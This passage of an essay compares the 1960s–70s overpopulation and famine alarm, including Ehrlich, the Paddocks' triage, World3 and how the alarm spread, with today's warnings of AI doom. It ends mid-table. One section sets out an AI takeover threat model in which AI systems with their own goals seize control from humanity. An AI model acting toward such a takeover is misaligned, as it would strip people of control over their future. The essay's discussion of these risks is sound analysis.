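# The overpopulation alarm of the 1960s and 1970s as a comparison for AI doom

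## What is being compared, and why?

In the 1960s and early 1970s, several prominent scientists forecast that population growth would soon cause enormous famines. The best known, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s no matter what anyone did to prevent it. Those famines did not come, and the world now feeds more than twice as many people as were alive when the book appeared.

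Respected people, including some who helped build the technology, now warn that artificial intelligence could kill or disempower humanity. Doubters often reply that eminent scientists were sure of mass death during the overpopulation alarm, and were wrong. *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (Pessimists Archive, 2023) makes the comparison directly, setting Ehrlich beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) also compares present fears about AI to the population forecasts.

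The overpopulation alarm is still in dispute. Ehrlich died in March 2026 (Deseret News, 2026), and a tribute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* called him a "visionary". In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) replied that anyone who uses that word should explain what the vision was.

### The population figures of 1968

About 3.5 billion people were alive in 1968. The world's population grew by 2.05 per cent that year, a little below the 1963 peak of 2.12 per cent, according to FRED's *Population Growth for World*, a table of World Bank data.

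Two per cent sounds small. Ehrlich explained it through births and deaths: if a thousand people have 30 births and 10 deaths in a year, they gain 20, which is 2 per cent. Adding 20 people a year to the original thousand would take fifty years to double it. But the added people have children too, so the growth compounds. A population that starts at P₀ and grows at a constant rate r reaches, after t years,

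P(t) = P₀ · e^(rt)

and it has doubled when e^(rt) = 2, that is, when

t = ln 2 / r = 0.693 / 0.02 ≈ 35 years.

Ehrlich estimated that the world's population would double in about 37 years, which corresponds to growth of just under 1.9 per cent a year. The previous doubling, from one billion to two, had taken some 80 years, and the one before that about 200. Poor countries were growing faster. He gave doubling times of 20 years for the Philippines, 22 for Brazil and 24 for Kenya, compared with 140 for the United Kingdom. A poor country whose population doubles in 25 years has to double its food, roads, power supply and teachers in the same time just to maintain its standard of living.

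The formula assumes a constant r, but r had fallen to 0.96 per cent by 2024, which gives a doubling time of about 72 years. The decline was slow enough that simple extrapolation stayed fairly accurate for decades. Constant growth of 2 per cent from 1968 would have produced seven billion people around 2003, and Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) puts that milestone in 2011. Official projections were more accurate. In January 1960 Time magazine reported that United Nations experts expected between six and seven billion people within 40 years, and the total passed six billion in 1999, so errors in projecting population do not explain why the famine forecasts failed.

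### Falling deaths and the demographic transition

Population grew so fast because death rates had fallen. Ehrlich's example was Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, where spraying with the insecticide DDT began in 1946 and quickly brought malaria under control. The island's death rate fell from 22 per thousand people in 1945 to ten in 1954. A lower death rate also explained why Costa Rica's population grew faster than Indonesia's in 1966. Costa Rica had 41 births per thousand people and Indonesia had about 46, but fewer than nine Costa Ricans per thousand died that year, compared with more than 20 Indonesians.

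Demographers explain such periods as part of the demographic transition, which *Human population growth and the demographic transition* (Bongaarts, 2009) describes in two phases. Before the transition, birth and death rates are both high and nearly equal, so the population hardly grows. In the first phase, the death rate falls while the birth rate stays the same, and growth speeds up. In the second, the birth rate falls too, and growth slows until the two rates are nearly equal again at a low level. The transition usually takes more than a century and leaves a much larger population.

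The industrial countries had largely been through this by the 1960s. Africa, Asia and Latin America were in the middle of it. Their version was steeper because antibiotics and vaccines reached them within a few years after the Second World War, before birth rates had begun to fall. The usual measure of childbearing is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at the birth rates of a given year. Bongaarts puts it at around six for these regions in the 1950s, when almost no one there used birth control.

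Ehrlich described the theory in his book, but he doubted that the latest figures justified relief. He mocked the "professional optimists" who announced the end of the population explosion at every dip in the birth rate. He also had a sound demographic reason to worry. Roughly 40 per cent of people in poor countries were under 15, so the next generation of parents had already been born and was unusually large. Even if each couple had fewer children than their own parents, total births could keep rising for years.

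Fertility in Asia and Latin America began to fall rapidly in the late 1960s, at about the time the book came out. Across the poorer regions as a whole, it fell from six children per woman to three within half a century. A reader in 1968 had good figures showing that population growth had accelerated, but almost none showing that it would slow.

### Malthus's argument

Fast growth is not yet famine. To get from one to the other, the forecasters relied on an argument that the English clergyman Thomas Malthus published in 1798. Its steps are these:

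1. People cannot live without food.
2. A population that nothing holds back keeps growing, and the growth compounds.
3. Food output cannot keep pace.
4. Sooner or later, therefore, something must hold numbers down.

According to *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health*, Malthus sorted the possible restraints on population growth into two groups. "Positive checks", such as disease, famine and war, raise the number of deaths. "Preventive checks" lower the number of births, and since there was no reliable contraception at the time, he meant restrictions on marriage.

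The argument depends on the third step. If population grows at a rate n and food output at a rate g, food per person grows at roughly g − n. In 1966, after bad harvests, world food output did not rise while population grew by about 2 per cent. Ehrlich, citing the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reported that each person on Earth had 2 per cent less to eat. A run of such years would end as Malthus predicted. But if g is 2.5 per cent and n is 2, the average person eats slightly better every year even as the population doubles. Which of these happens is an empirical question, because g depends on seed, fertiliser, water, prices and how governments treat farmers.

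The record up to the 1960s gave Malthus only weak support. For a century after his death in 1834, food production largely kept up with a slowly growing population. He had dropped or softened some of his conclusions in the second edition of his essay, according to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*, though hardly anyone noticed. Deseret News still counts at least six books that revived his argument in the two decades after the Second World War. Writers in this tradition, the neo-Malthusians, kept his reasoning but called for birth control instead of late marriage.

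Part of their case, that population growth must eventually stop, was beyond dispute. Ehrlich calculated that if the population kept doubling every 37 years, it would reach sixty million billion after nine centuries, about a hundred people for every square yard of land and sea. Growth would therefore have to end through what he called a "birth rate solution" or a "death rate solution". But he also needed to show when it would end and whether births would fall or deaths would rise, which the calculation could not establish. For that he had to rely on evidence about harvests and birth rates in the next few years, which was much less certain than his arithmetic.

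### What "AI doom" means

AI doom is the claim that advanced AI is likely, or likely enough to matter, to kill humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 with a version of this claim. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, records him as seeing a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as a private citizen has of stopping the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process.

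The comparison is tempting partly because of Christiano's standing. He sits on the board of OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center. As Gibbs (2026) notes in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, he also helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. Christiano asserted a high risk, whereas Ehrlich announced an outcome. If the three years pass without disaster, that will therefore count against Christiano's estimate without refuting it, while a decade without the predicted famines refuted Ehrlich.

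### Herding, information cascades and correlated error

When many well-informed people turn out to be wrong together, it matters how they came to agree. One possibility is herding, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it, so agreement grows without new evidence. The standard illustration, from the economist Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), is of diners choosing between two restaurants.

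A hundred people arrive one after another to choose between restaurants A and B. They all start out knowing that A has a 51 per cent chance of being better. Each has also had a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable but sometimes wrong. Ninety-nine tips favour B. The one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes in. The second diner infers that the first had a tip for A. It cancels her own tip for B, so she falls back on the 51 per cent and also chooses A. The third diner knows that the second would have chosen A whatever her tip, so he learns nothing from her choice. His own tip for B is cancelled by the first diner's tip, and he chooses A too. The same goes for everyone after him, so all hundred end up in A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

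From the second diner onwards, this is an information cascade, in which each person sensibly follows those in front without using their own private evidence. To someone across the street, the full dining room looks like a hundred opinions in favour of A, but it reflects only the first diner's opinion.

Agreement alone does not reveal a cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares people who see only what others choose with people who also see the evidence behind the choice. Members of each group end up acting alike, but the second group settles on the right answer if it is large enough. Economists call either outcome a herd, a wider use of the word than the everyday one. To judge whether a body of experts is in a cascade, we therefore need to know whether they shared their data and reasoning or only their conclusions.

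People can also make the same mistake without copying one another, because they rely on the same source, model or assumption. This is correlated error. Suppose the hundred diners never see each other, but all of them have read the same guidebook, whose author last ate at A before the good cook left. All of them go to A. In a cascade, asking the diners what they had privately heard would expose the mistake at once, since 99 of them would name B. That remedy fails here because all hundred would repeat the guidebook's advice. Scientists who had each separately assumed that harvests could not rise quickly would be in the same position as the guidebook's readers.

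The cascade model is also limited in explaining the population case, because rational imitation can lead a crowd to a wrong belief but cannot often make it certain of that belief. In Banerjee's example, a diner who holds a tip for B and walks into A is only 51 per cent sure of the choice. More generally, the economists Eyster and Rabin show that if fully rational people have a 40 per cent chance of settling on the wrong restaurant, their average confidence when they do so cannot exceed 60 per cent. Ehrlich was certain, so if herding explains beliefs like his, people must have treated repeated opinions as independent confirmation, or something other than imitation must have made them confident.

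### Two claims and two readings

"The overpopulation alarm" covers two claims, one much stronger than the other. The famine forecast was that mass famine in the 1970s or 1980s could no longer be prevented. The population concern was that fast population growth was a serious problem and called for action. Ehrlich argued for both, often on the same page, and his critics have tended to reject both together. But the concern doesn't depend on the forecast. It rests on little more than the growth rates and the cost of doubling a poor country's schools and farms in a generation, while the forecast also requires a claim about harvests over the next few years and a claim that every remedy would fail.

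Many people held the first claim without the second. About fifteen years after Ehrlich's book, when its deadline had largely passed, Alan Sweezy argued in *Is the Population Bomb Still Ticking?* that it was. Much of the poor world was still growing at close to 2 per cent a year and would face a grim prospect unless the rate came down, but he set no date for a famine. People can give opposite answers about whether the experts of the time were wrong, or whether they agreed with each other, depending on which claim they mean, and much of the quarrel over Ehrlich consists of such answers.

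The overpopulation alarm may have been a case of herding, in which eminent people took it from each other and their agreement made thin evidence look strong. It may instead have been a reasonable concern that later developments addressed. *Population decline*, a 2024 review, leans towards the second explanation, arguing that the disaster did not happen largely because a technical revolution in agriculture raised food output as population grew. The best-known part of that revolution was the Green Revolution, the spread from the 1960s of high-yielding wheat and rice, grown with fertiliser and irrigation, in Asia and Latin America. If the alarm was herding, a consensus of worried scientists today is weaker evidence than it looks. If events overtook a reasonable concern, the scientists' judgement was better than its reputation, and the lesson is more about how quickly circumstances can change.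 Both explanations may be partly right, since people may have had good grounds for concern and also adopted the forecast from one another.

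## What did the overpopulation forecasters predict?

Two of the best-known books of the alarm predicted famine outright. They were *Famine 1975!* (1967), by the brothers William and Paul Paddock, and Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968). In *The Limits to Growth*, which is often grouped with them, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) described a collapse that might be a century away and that they thought people could still avoid. Official American reports of the period called for action and did not treat famine as inevitable.

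### Famine by 1975

William Paddock was an agronomist and Paul a retired State Department official. *A Matter of Fertility* (Trumbo, 1969), a statistician's review of their book, sets out the argument in steps:

1. Populations in poor countries are growing explosively while their farm output stands still.
2. By 1975, several of these countries will have reached a food crisis.
3. They will be unable to pay for all the food they need to import, so they will depend on charity.
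4. Only wheat matters for famine relief, and only the United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina grow significant amounts of it.
5. Of these four, only the United States has a history of giving wheat away.
6. Even if it farms all its land, the United States will not have enough for everyone who is starving.
7. It must therefore choose which countries to feed.

The argument depends on the first two steps, and they depend on timing. Food output could rise in many ways and birth rates could fall, as Japan's had. The Paddocks claimed, according to the October 1968 notice *Book Review*, that neither would happen soon enough. They knew that the plant breeder Norman Borlaug was developing high-yielding wheat, but The PorPor Books Blog recounts that they thought it would do too little to save countries such as India and Egypt.

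The Paddocks were more confident than their evidence allowed. In their book, they recall a professor's advice to discard statistics that went against one's "reasoned judgment", and say that it had proved useful many times. Trumbo thought the book showed the effects of this advice. In one diagram, the Paddocks invited readers to compare a steeply rising line for population with a line for food production per person. But food production per person already accounts for population growth, so comparing the two lines counts that growth twice. The food line merely fluctuated up to 1965 and plunged only in the part that the Paddocks had projected.

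Trumbo also doubted the fifth step, because Canada, Australia and Argentina would come under heavy moral and political pressure to give food away if a worldwide famine approached. He still found the central theme plausible enough to deserve serious thought, and said almost any data on food and population looked disagreeable without much manipulation.

### Choosing whom to feed

For the choice in the last step, the Paddocks borrowed triage from military medicine. When a dressing station has more casualties than its doctors can treat, the doctors set aside those who will die anyway and those who will recover anyway, and treat the ones whose survival depends on prompt care. The Paddocks proposed that the United States sort hungry countries in the same way. They described seven countries and asked readers to classify them before looking up the authors' answers. The PorPor Books Blog lists these:

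| Class | Countries |
|---|---|
| Can't be saved | Egypt, Haiti, India |
| Walking wounded, who will survive without aid | The Gambia, Libya |
| Should receive food | Pakistan, Tunisia |

The tests were partly political, since one of the factors the Paddocks weighed was a country's military value to the United States. They accepted that conditions in the abandoned countries would get worse immediately, but wrote that to send food there was "to throw sand in the ocean".

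Ehrlich saw "no rational choice" except to adopt some version of this plan, and thought *Famine 1975!* might come to be seen as one of the most important books of the age. He was a little more cautious about India, writing that it should receive no more food if the Paddocks had classified it correctly. He suggested sorting regions as well as countries, so that West Pakistan might get aid and East Pakistan might not.

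If a wrong forecast led the United States to class a country as hopeless under triage, that country would lose food that could have kept its people alive, and the resulting deaths would look like proof that the forecast had been right.

### How sure Ehrlich was

Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb* with his wife, Anne, was certain that mass famine was coming. He wrote that its exact scale and consequences were difficult to guess, then added, "But there will be famines."

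The book put current deaths from starvation at a minimum of three and a half million a year, mostly children. Hundreds of millions of deaths in a decade would mean at least 200 million, or 20 million a year, almost six times that minimum.

To show how the crisis might unfold, Ehrlich wrote three scenarios:

- In the first, food riots and famine in China feed a war with the United States over Thailand. American forces use nuclear weapons, and fallout from five Chinese bombs kills more than 100 million Americans.
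- In the second, a decade of famines turns most of the world against the United States. A nuclear war in 1980 makes the northern two-thirds of the Earth uninhabitable, and the last humans die out slowly in the south.
- In the third, which he called cheerful, the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt, the Pope approves contraception and abortion, and perhaps half a billion people starve. The survivors then aim for a world population of 1.5 billion in 2100.

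He told readers that his scenarios were "just possibilities, not predictions", and his defenders have a fair point when they object to critics who treat the details as forecasts. But the disclaimer covers only the details, because in the next sentence he wrote that none of the scenarios would come true as stated but that they described the kinds of disasters that "will occur". Every scenario included mass famine, and he challenged readers to write a more optimistic one than the third.

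In the last chapter of *The Population Bomb*, "What If I'm Wrong?", Ehrlich called it "highly unlikely" that technology or a change in behaviour would avert the disaster, but argued that it hardly mattered whether he was wrong. He modelled the argument on Pascal's wager, which holds that believing in God is the safe choice because a believer loses nothing if God does not exist. He reasoned that acting on his advice would save the world if he was right, and would still leave people "better fed, better housed, and happier" if he was wrong.

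The wager works only if the precautions do little harm, and some of his could have done great harm. Besides endorsing triage, he wrote that the United States should have pressed India to carry out a proposal to sterilise all fathers of three or more children, and sent helicopters and doctors to help. He called this "coercion in a good cause". If the forecast was wrong, Indians who lost food aid or were sterilised under these policies would not have been better off.

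### India

Both books used India as their test case. In 1966 the United States shipped India nine million tons of wheat, a quarter of the American crop. An Indian diplomat, Madan Kaul, hoped that India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971. Ehrlich called this a fantasy and wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient by then, "if ever". The 1971 edition of his book omitted that remark.

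Critics often quote Ehrlich as saying that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980, and the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap attributes the line to him. In the 1968 edition, the words belong to Raymond Ewell, one of two experts whom Ehrlich cited on India's food supply and plainly agreed with. But in his full statement, Ewell said that India could feed the extra people by 2000, and perhaps even by 1990, because the obstacle was the time needed to learn new techniques.

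The arithmetic behind Ewell's worry was reasonable. India had somewhat more than 500 million people and was adding 14 to 18 million a year, or roughly 200 million over thirteen years. To keep pace, food output had to grow by about 2.6 per cent a year. Ewell's pessimistic and optimistic views differed by ten years on when Indian farmers could achieve that growth.

The other expert, Louis Bean, looked at eighteen years of Indian grain production and concluded that the current harvest of 93 to 95 million tons was about the maximum. He put the odds at two to one that production would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. Ehrlich mentioned new varieties of wheat and rice as a hopeful sign but thought it too early to evaluate them.

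*Famine 1975!* also quotes Ewell. In the passage, which a 1973 article in the Watchtower library of religious magazines reprints, he warned that "if present trends continue, it seems likely" that a famine "affecting hundreds of millions" would strike India, Pakistan and China early in the 1970s. On his opening page, Ehrlich forecast deaths on a similar scale without any such condition. Readers of both books might have taken them for separate assessments of India, although both drew on Ewell's opinion.

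### When the famines would come

The dates in Ehrlich's central forecast changed between versions:

| Version | When the famines would come |
|---|---|
| Article in New Scientist, December 1967 | Between 1970 and 1985 |
| *The Population Bomb*, 1968 edition | "In the 1970's" |
| Later editions | "In the 1970s and 1980s" |

The dates for the article come from PaperBackSwap, which also attributes to it a sentence about "the 1970s and 1980s". That wording comes from later editions, so the site has probably combined two texts. The 1968 wording is more certain, because Fifth Estate's *Earth Read-Out* (1969) quotes it in a review and it still appeared in the twelfth printing, in February 1970.

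The chapters of the 1968 edition were less specific about timing than its first page. In them Ehrlich expected large famines "in the next decade or so". His scenarios covered about fifteen years, and in the third the deaths ended by 1985. The later wording therefore brought the first page closer to what the rest of the book, and apparently the article, had said. It also gave the forecast ten more years before anyone could call it wrong. It kept the claim that no crash programme could prevent the famines.

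### How World3 works

Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials. They used a computer model called World3 to study how population and industry would behave over a century or more as both approached the planet's limits.

The model keeps track of five main stocks, which the book calls levels: population, capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Each year, flows raise or lower them. A simplified version of its core looks like this:

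Population next year = P + bP − dP

Industrial capital next year = K + iQ − K/L

Resources next year = R − uP

Here P is the population, b its birth rate and d its death rate. K is industrial capital, such as factories and machines, which produces output Q each year. A share i of that output goes into new capital, and old capital wears out after an average of L years. R is the remaining stock of nonrenewable resources, and u is the amount each person uses in a year.

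Births and investment form positive feedback loops. More people have more children, who later become parents, and more factories produce more machines for building factories. On their own, these loops make population and industrial capital grow exponentially. Deaths and the wearing out of equipment form negative loops, which hold growth back.

The results come from how the stocks affect one another. The death rate rises when food per person falls or pollution increases, and pollution also reduces harvests. Better health services lower the death rate. Resource use per person climbs steeply as a country industrialises and grows richer, then levels off. Education, family planning and higher incomes affect the birth rate, often after a long delay.

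The model's limits are physical. Its stock of resources, R, starts at a fixed amount and can only fall. As R falls, industry has to put more of its capital into extracting the same quantity of resources, which leaves less for everything else. The model also limits how much land farmers can cultivate and how fast the environment can make pollution harmless.

Meadows and colleagues used a French riddle to explain why a limit can arrive suddenly. A water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. If the owner waits until it covers half the pond before cutting it back, he will have one day left. Delays in responding leave even less time. Like Ehrlich, they pointed out that the next generation of parents had already been born, and they saw no possibility that population would level off before 2000. A system that reacts late can overshoot its limit and then damage what supports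 it, as deer without predators overgraze their range.

### What the standard run showed

In the standard run, the team let existing trends continue. The book's first conclusion is that growth would then reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the probable result would be a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity". Herrington (2022), who compared the model with real data in *The Limits to Growth model*, puts the decline in the first half of the twenty-first century, with food, living standards and finally population falling.

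Population growth was not the only cause of collapse in *The Limits to Growth*. In another run of its World3 model, the team kept the conditions of the standard run but held the population constant after 1975. Industry kept growing, used up the resources and collapsed anyway. This result is hard to reconcile with Ehrlich's claim in *The Population Bomb* that population control was "the only answer", because in World3 the growth of industry had to stop too.

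Later writers, Herrington among them, call the model runs scenarios. Meadows and colleagues wrote in 1972 that their graphs were "not exact predictions" for any particular year and showed only the system's tendencies. They compared the model to a ball thrown into the air. Anyone knows that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting exactly when and where it will land takes much better information. Their model had one average population for the whole world, one class of pollutant and one general resource, and it left out national borders, trade balances and politics. It was far too coarse to predict when a famine would strike India. Meadows and colleagues used it to compare what happened under different assumptions, including larger reserves, pollution controls, better harvests and "perfect" birth control.

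*The Limits to Growth* expressed confidence in the general pattern and stated that further revisions were not expected to alter its broad conclusions substantially. That confidence depended on the limits built into its model, which critics later attacked. But its second conclusion was that people could change the trends and reach a stable state in which everyone's basic needs were met. Its warning was therefore conditional. A peaceful 1970s and 1980s could not refute it, and the failure of Ehrlich's forecast is little evidence for or against it.

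### The official reports

In February 1966 President Lyndon Johnson asked his Science Advisory Committee to study the world food problem. Its panel reported in June 1967, the same year *Famine 1975!* was published. *Letter From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (Hornig, 1967) gave the President the panel's four basic conclusions. The first was that mastering the problem would require an effort "unprecedented in human history". The second was that the food supply was critical until 1985, and that population programmes had to start immediately if there was to be a solution after that. The other two linked food to economic development in the hungry countries and called for the whole of American economic aid to be used against the problem, together with the efforts of other countries and organisations.

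The panel expected the effort to be enormous, but recommended it because it thought the problem could be solved and mass famine avoided. Schmitt, who read all three volumes for a talk on the physical resources for producing food, thought the study struck "a realistic middle ground".

President Johnson used darker language in *The President's Foreword to the Report of the World Food Panel* (1967), writing that the shadow of "impending famine" had grown and that poor countries were losing the race between food and population. In his State of the Union address that year, quoted in Hamilton's *The War Against Hunger*, he ranked that race as humanity's greatest challenge after the pursuit of peace. Yet he ended the foreword by appealing for a massive joint effort to help poor countries help themselves, which is nearly the opposite of triage.

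The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, published *The Growth of World Population* in 1963 and *Rapid Population Growth* in 1971. Both expressed concern about population growth, but neither forecast unavoidable famine. The 1963 report recommended research and training, while the 1971 report covered policy and the consequences of fast growth, especially for development.

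Ehrlich compared the Academy's population committee to scientists on a sinking ship who refuse to man the pumps and instead set up a study of marine engineering. He was reacting to a letter in the journal Science, written in answer to a critic, in which the committee said that zero population growth might be essential in the long run but had little support as a goal of current policy. The committee's chairman, William McElroy, then told Ehrlich that the letter had misrepresented the committee and that he almost completely agreed with the critic. The dispute was about whether voluntary family planning could slow growth enough. The exchange shows that some official scientists were more worried in private than their committee was in print, but it doesn't show that they thought famine was inevitable.

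### From the weakest claim to the strongest

The table arranges the claims by strength. *The Limits to Growth* appears only in the first row because the collapse it described was avoidable and had no fixed date.

| Claim | Who held it | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| World population will double within a few decades | United Nations experts; Ehrlich; Meadows and colleagues | Six to seven billion people by 2000; doubling in about 37 years; doubling in 33 years at the 1970 rate |
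| Fast growth slows development | National Academy of Sciences; Ehrlich | Poor countries must spend heavily on a growing population merely to maintain living standards |
| Food needs urgent action | President's Science Advisory Committee, as reported by Hornig; Johnson | A massive effort can master the problem, with population programmes starting at once to help after 1985 |
| Mass famine is unavoidable | William and Paul Paddock; Ehrlich | Food crises in several countries by 1975, with too little American wheat to save everyone; hundreds of millions of deaths in the 1970s |

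## How did the alarm spread among scientists and governments?

Little in *The Population Bomb* was new when Ehrlich published it in 1968. He took its argument from a line of American writers that began with two biologists in the 1920s, and a rich businessman had been advertising that argument since 1954.

### From Pearl and East to Ehrlich

The two biologists were Raymond Pearl of Johns Hopkins University and Edward East of Harvard. In 1920 Pearl and his colleague Lowell Reed put Malthus's theory into mathematical form, as the historian Merchant (2022) recounts in *Environmental Malthusianism and demography*. They used what is now called the logistic curve:

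dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K)

Here P is the population, r is its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K is the largest number the land can support. A small population grows at nearly the rate r, and growth slows to zero as P approaches K. American growth did slow after the First World War, and Pearl concluded that the country was nearing its limit. But growth would also have slowed if couples had simply wanted fewer children. East pointed to soil erosion as a sign of overpopulation and calculated that the Earth could support 5.2 billion people.

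In the 1930s the American population grew more slowly than East and Pearl had predicted, although food was abundant. East went back to plant genetics, and Pearl renounced his earlier theories.

Guy Irving Burch kept the argument about overpopulation alive. He was a eugenicist who campaigned against immigration, not a scientist, and he founded the Population Reference Bureau to bring population statistics to the public. By 1937 he was writing of a "population explosion", while demographers feared that the American population would shrink. In 1945 he and the sociologist Elmer Pendell published a book, later reissued as *Human Breeding and Survival*, that cited Pearl's and East's interwar work. It put the Earth's limit at 2.5 billion people, less than half of East's figure. According to Merchant, Burch and Pendell misread experts who had argued that the Earth could provide for everyone then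 alive, about 2.5 billion people, if resources were better distributed, and took this figure for a maximum.

Two bestsellers of 1948 carried the case to a mass audience: *Road to Survival*, by the ornithologist William Vogt, and *Our Plundered Planet*, by Fairfield Osborn, the head of New York's zoological society. According to Merchant, both men took their population analysis entirely from Burch and Pendell's book and other publications of the Bureau. *The Post War Intellectual Roots of the Population Bomb* (Desrochers and Hoffbauer, 2009) cites an estimate that Vogt's book reached between 20 and 30 million people, helped by a condensed version in Reader's Digest. Vogt did add something of his own, since he had studied population and resources in Latin America and had seen its poverty at first hand. But the economist Erich Zimmermann wrote in 1951 that some expert had already made almost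 every point in the two books. He thought their strength lay in their "evangelistic zeal" and in bringing separate warnings together.

Ehrlich came across the argument as a student at the University of Pennsylvania. He and his housemates passed Vogt's book around, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, and he later traced his Malthusian beliefs to a lecture Vogt gave in the early 1950s. Ehrlich listed Osborn's book in the bibliography of *The Population Bomb*. He took his doubling times for Kenya, Brazil and other countries from the Population Reference Bureau.

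Ehrlich's evidence was thin. Merchant points out that he blamed population growth for environmental damage without comparing fast-growing places with slow-growing ones or running a simulation. He opened the first chapter of *The Population Bomb* with a taxi ride through a crowded part of Delhi in 1966, after which he said he knew "the feel of overpopulation". But Delhi then had about 2.8 million people and Paris about 8 million, as Smithsonian magazine notes, and most of Delhi's newcomers over the next decade were migrants looking for work. The book's recent harvest figures were better evidence, but the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had already published them.

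Part of the case rested on new facts. By 1949 demographers such as Frank Notestein of Princeton had noticed that death rates were falling steeply in some colonies that had not industrialised, so their populations were growing fast. Burch, who had been predicting a population explosion for more than ten years before the figures showed one, then shifted his warnings to Africa, Asia and Latin America.

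### Hugh Moore's pamphlet and advertisements

Hugh Moore, who had made his fortune from Dixie paper cups, read Vogt's book, found Burch and Pendell through its footnotes, and became Burch's friend. In 1954 he published *The Population Bomb*, a 22-page pamphlet in which he argued that population growth in poor countries would lead to communism and nuclear war. Desrochers and Hoffbauer count thirteen editions and nearly a million and a half copies by 1967, while a note in Ehrlich's book gives a total of more than two million copies.

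Moore seems to have invented neither "population bomb" nor "population explosion", though the same note credits him with both and Penn Libraries' *Hugh Moore Fund Collection*, a guide to his papers, credits him with the second. Burch was using "population explosion" in 1937, and according to Textbook History, the biologist Karl Sax had taken up the image of a population bomb by 1951. But Moore's pamphlet made "population bomb" a common phrase. In 1956 the director of the Population Reference Bureau used it as the title of an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and a year later a Stanford chemist, J. Murray Luck, discussed it in an address that the journal Science printed.

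Moore and his ally William Draper, a general, also bought full-page advertisements in the country's major newspapers, with headings in 1968 that included "Have you ever been mugged?" and "This is the crime explosion". They did this through the Population Crisis Committee, which Merchant says they founded at the request of Reimert Ravenholt, the official in charge of population at USAID, the American foreign aid agency. Ravenholt wanted public pressure for a bigger budget. Newspaper readers saw private citizens urging the government to act and could not know that an official had asked them to.

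The campaign repeated Burch's case and added a list of American problems, such as crime and polluted water, which it presented as proof that the United States had too many people.

### The foundations

John D. Rockefeller III thought Moore's pamphlet was a mistake that would cause a panic. In 1952 he and Notestein had set up the Population Council, which passed money from large American foundations to family planning programmes abroad. Together, the Council and the Ford Foundation soon became the largest source of funds for demography in the United States. The Council's leaders worried that population would grow faster than the economy in poor countries. Most demographers rejected the environmental version of the alarm, but it helped them raise money, and they largely kept their objections to themselves until the late 1960s.

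The two camps worked together. The Council helped the Population Reference Bureau get money from Ford and paid for contraceptive research by Planned Parenthood, where Vogt was executive director in the 1950s. Rockefeller's brother Laurance had helped Osborn found the Conservation Foundation, which also tried to slow population growth in poor countries.

This alliance did produce new research. In 1958 the demographer Ansley Coale and the economist Edgar Hoover published a World Bank-funded simulation of India's economy. They found that halving the birth rate would make India's income per head 40 per cent higher over the next 30 years. Merchant objects that their starting assumptions entirely determined this result, but that is true of any simulation and matters only if the assumptions were wrong or untested. A better objection is that the study's promoters, including Moore and the Council,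 presented it to governments around the world as definitive proof.

In 1963 a National Academy of Sciences panel funded by the Council repeated the result without further research. An official who consulted Coale and Hoover, the Council and the Academy would therefore have heard about the same simulation three times. Because it simulated income, it supported the concern about population but was not evidence that famine was unavoidable.

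### How Ehrlich became famous

David Brower, who ran the Sierra Club, a conservation organisation, asked Ehrlich to write a book quickly, hoping it would influence the 1968 election. In his foreword, Brower recalled that the club had first called uncontrolled population growth a menace only twelve years earlier. He wrote that people used to complain when he mentioned population in his speeches, but later complained more loudly if he forgot to.

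Paul and Anne Ehrlich wrote the first draft of *The Population Bomb* in about three weeks from Paul's lecture notes, and Ballantine sold the paperback for 95 cents. Brower and the publisher asked Moore to let them borrow his title. Moore agreed and mailed the book to his supporters, telling them in an enclosed letter that it expressed his own view.

No major newspaper reviewed *The Population Bomb* for four months after it was published. Ehrlich promoted it at scores of events, perhaps hundreds, and television news took up the subject. In August 1969, according to a transcript from Retro Report, an ABC newsreader said that overpopulation "has stolen upon us" and was getting worse every week.

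Ehrlich's book was already selling well before he appeared on Johnny Carson's "Tonight Show" in February 1970. Ballantine had printed it ten times by December 1969. On the show he made the same case as in the book, and he was funny and blunt. Thousands of viewers wrote in, and the book rose quickly up the bestseller lists. Carson had him back in April, just before the first Earth Day, and they talked for more than an hour to an audience of tens of millions. The Conversation reports that Ehrlich appeared on the show more than 20 times and that the book had sold more than two million copies by 1971. Desrochers and Hoffbauer give a figure of three million by 1990.

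In 1968 Ehrlich also founded Zero Population Growth with Richard Bowers and Charles Remington, as Nater (2026) records in *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing*. The group campaigned for explicit limits on childbearing, beginning in the United States. Its name was an old slogan that the demographer Kingsley Davis had revived in a 1967 talk to the National Academy of Sciences, later published in *Science*. Davis's new argument was that voluntary family planning could not slow population growth fast enough. He was the only prominent demographer to join the group's board.

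### Statements signed by scientists

Scientists also put their names to public statements, four of which are in the table.

| Statement | Date | Signatories | Nobel winners | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to the United Nations | November 1960 | 172, from 19 countries | 39 | Mixed: scientists, writers, politicians |
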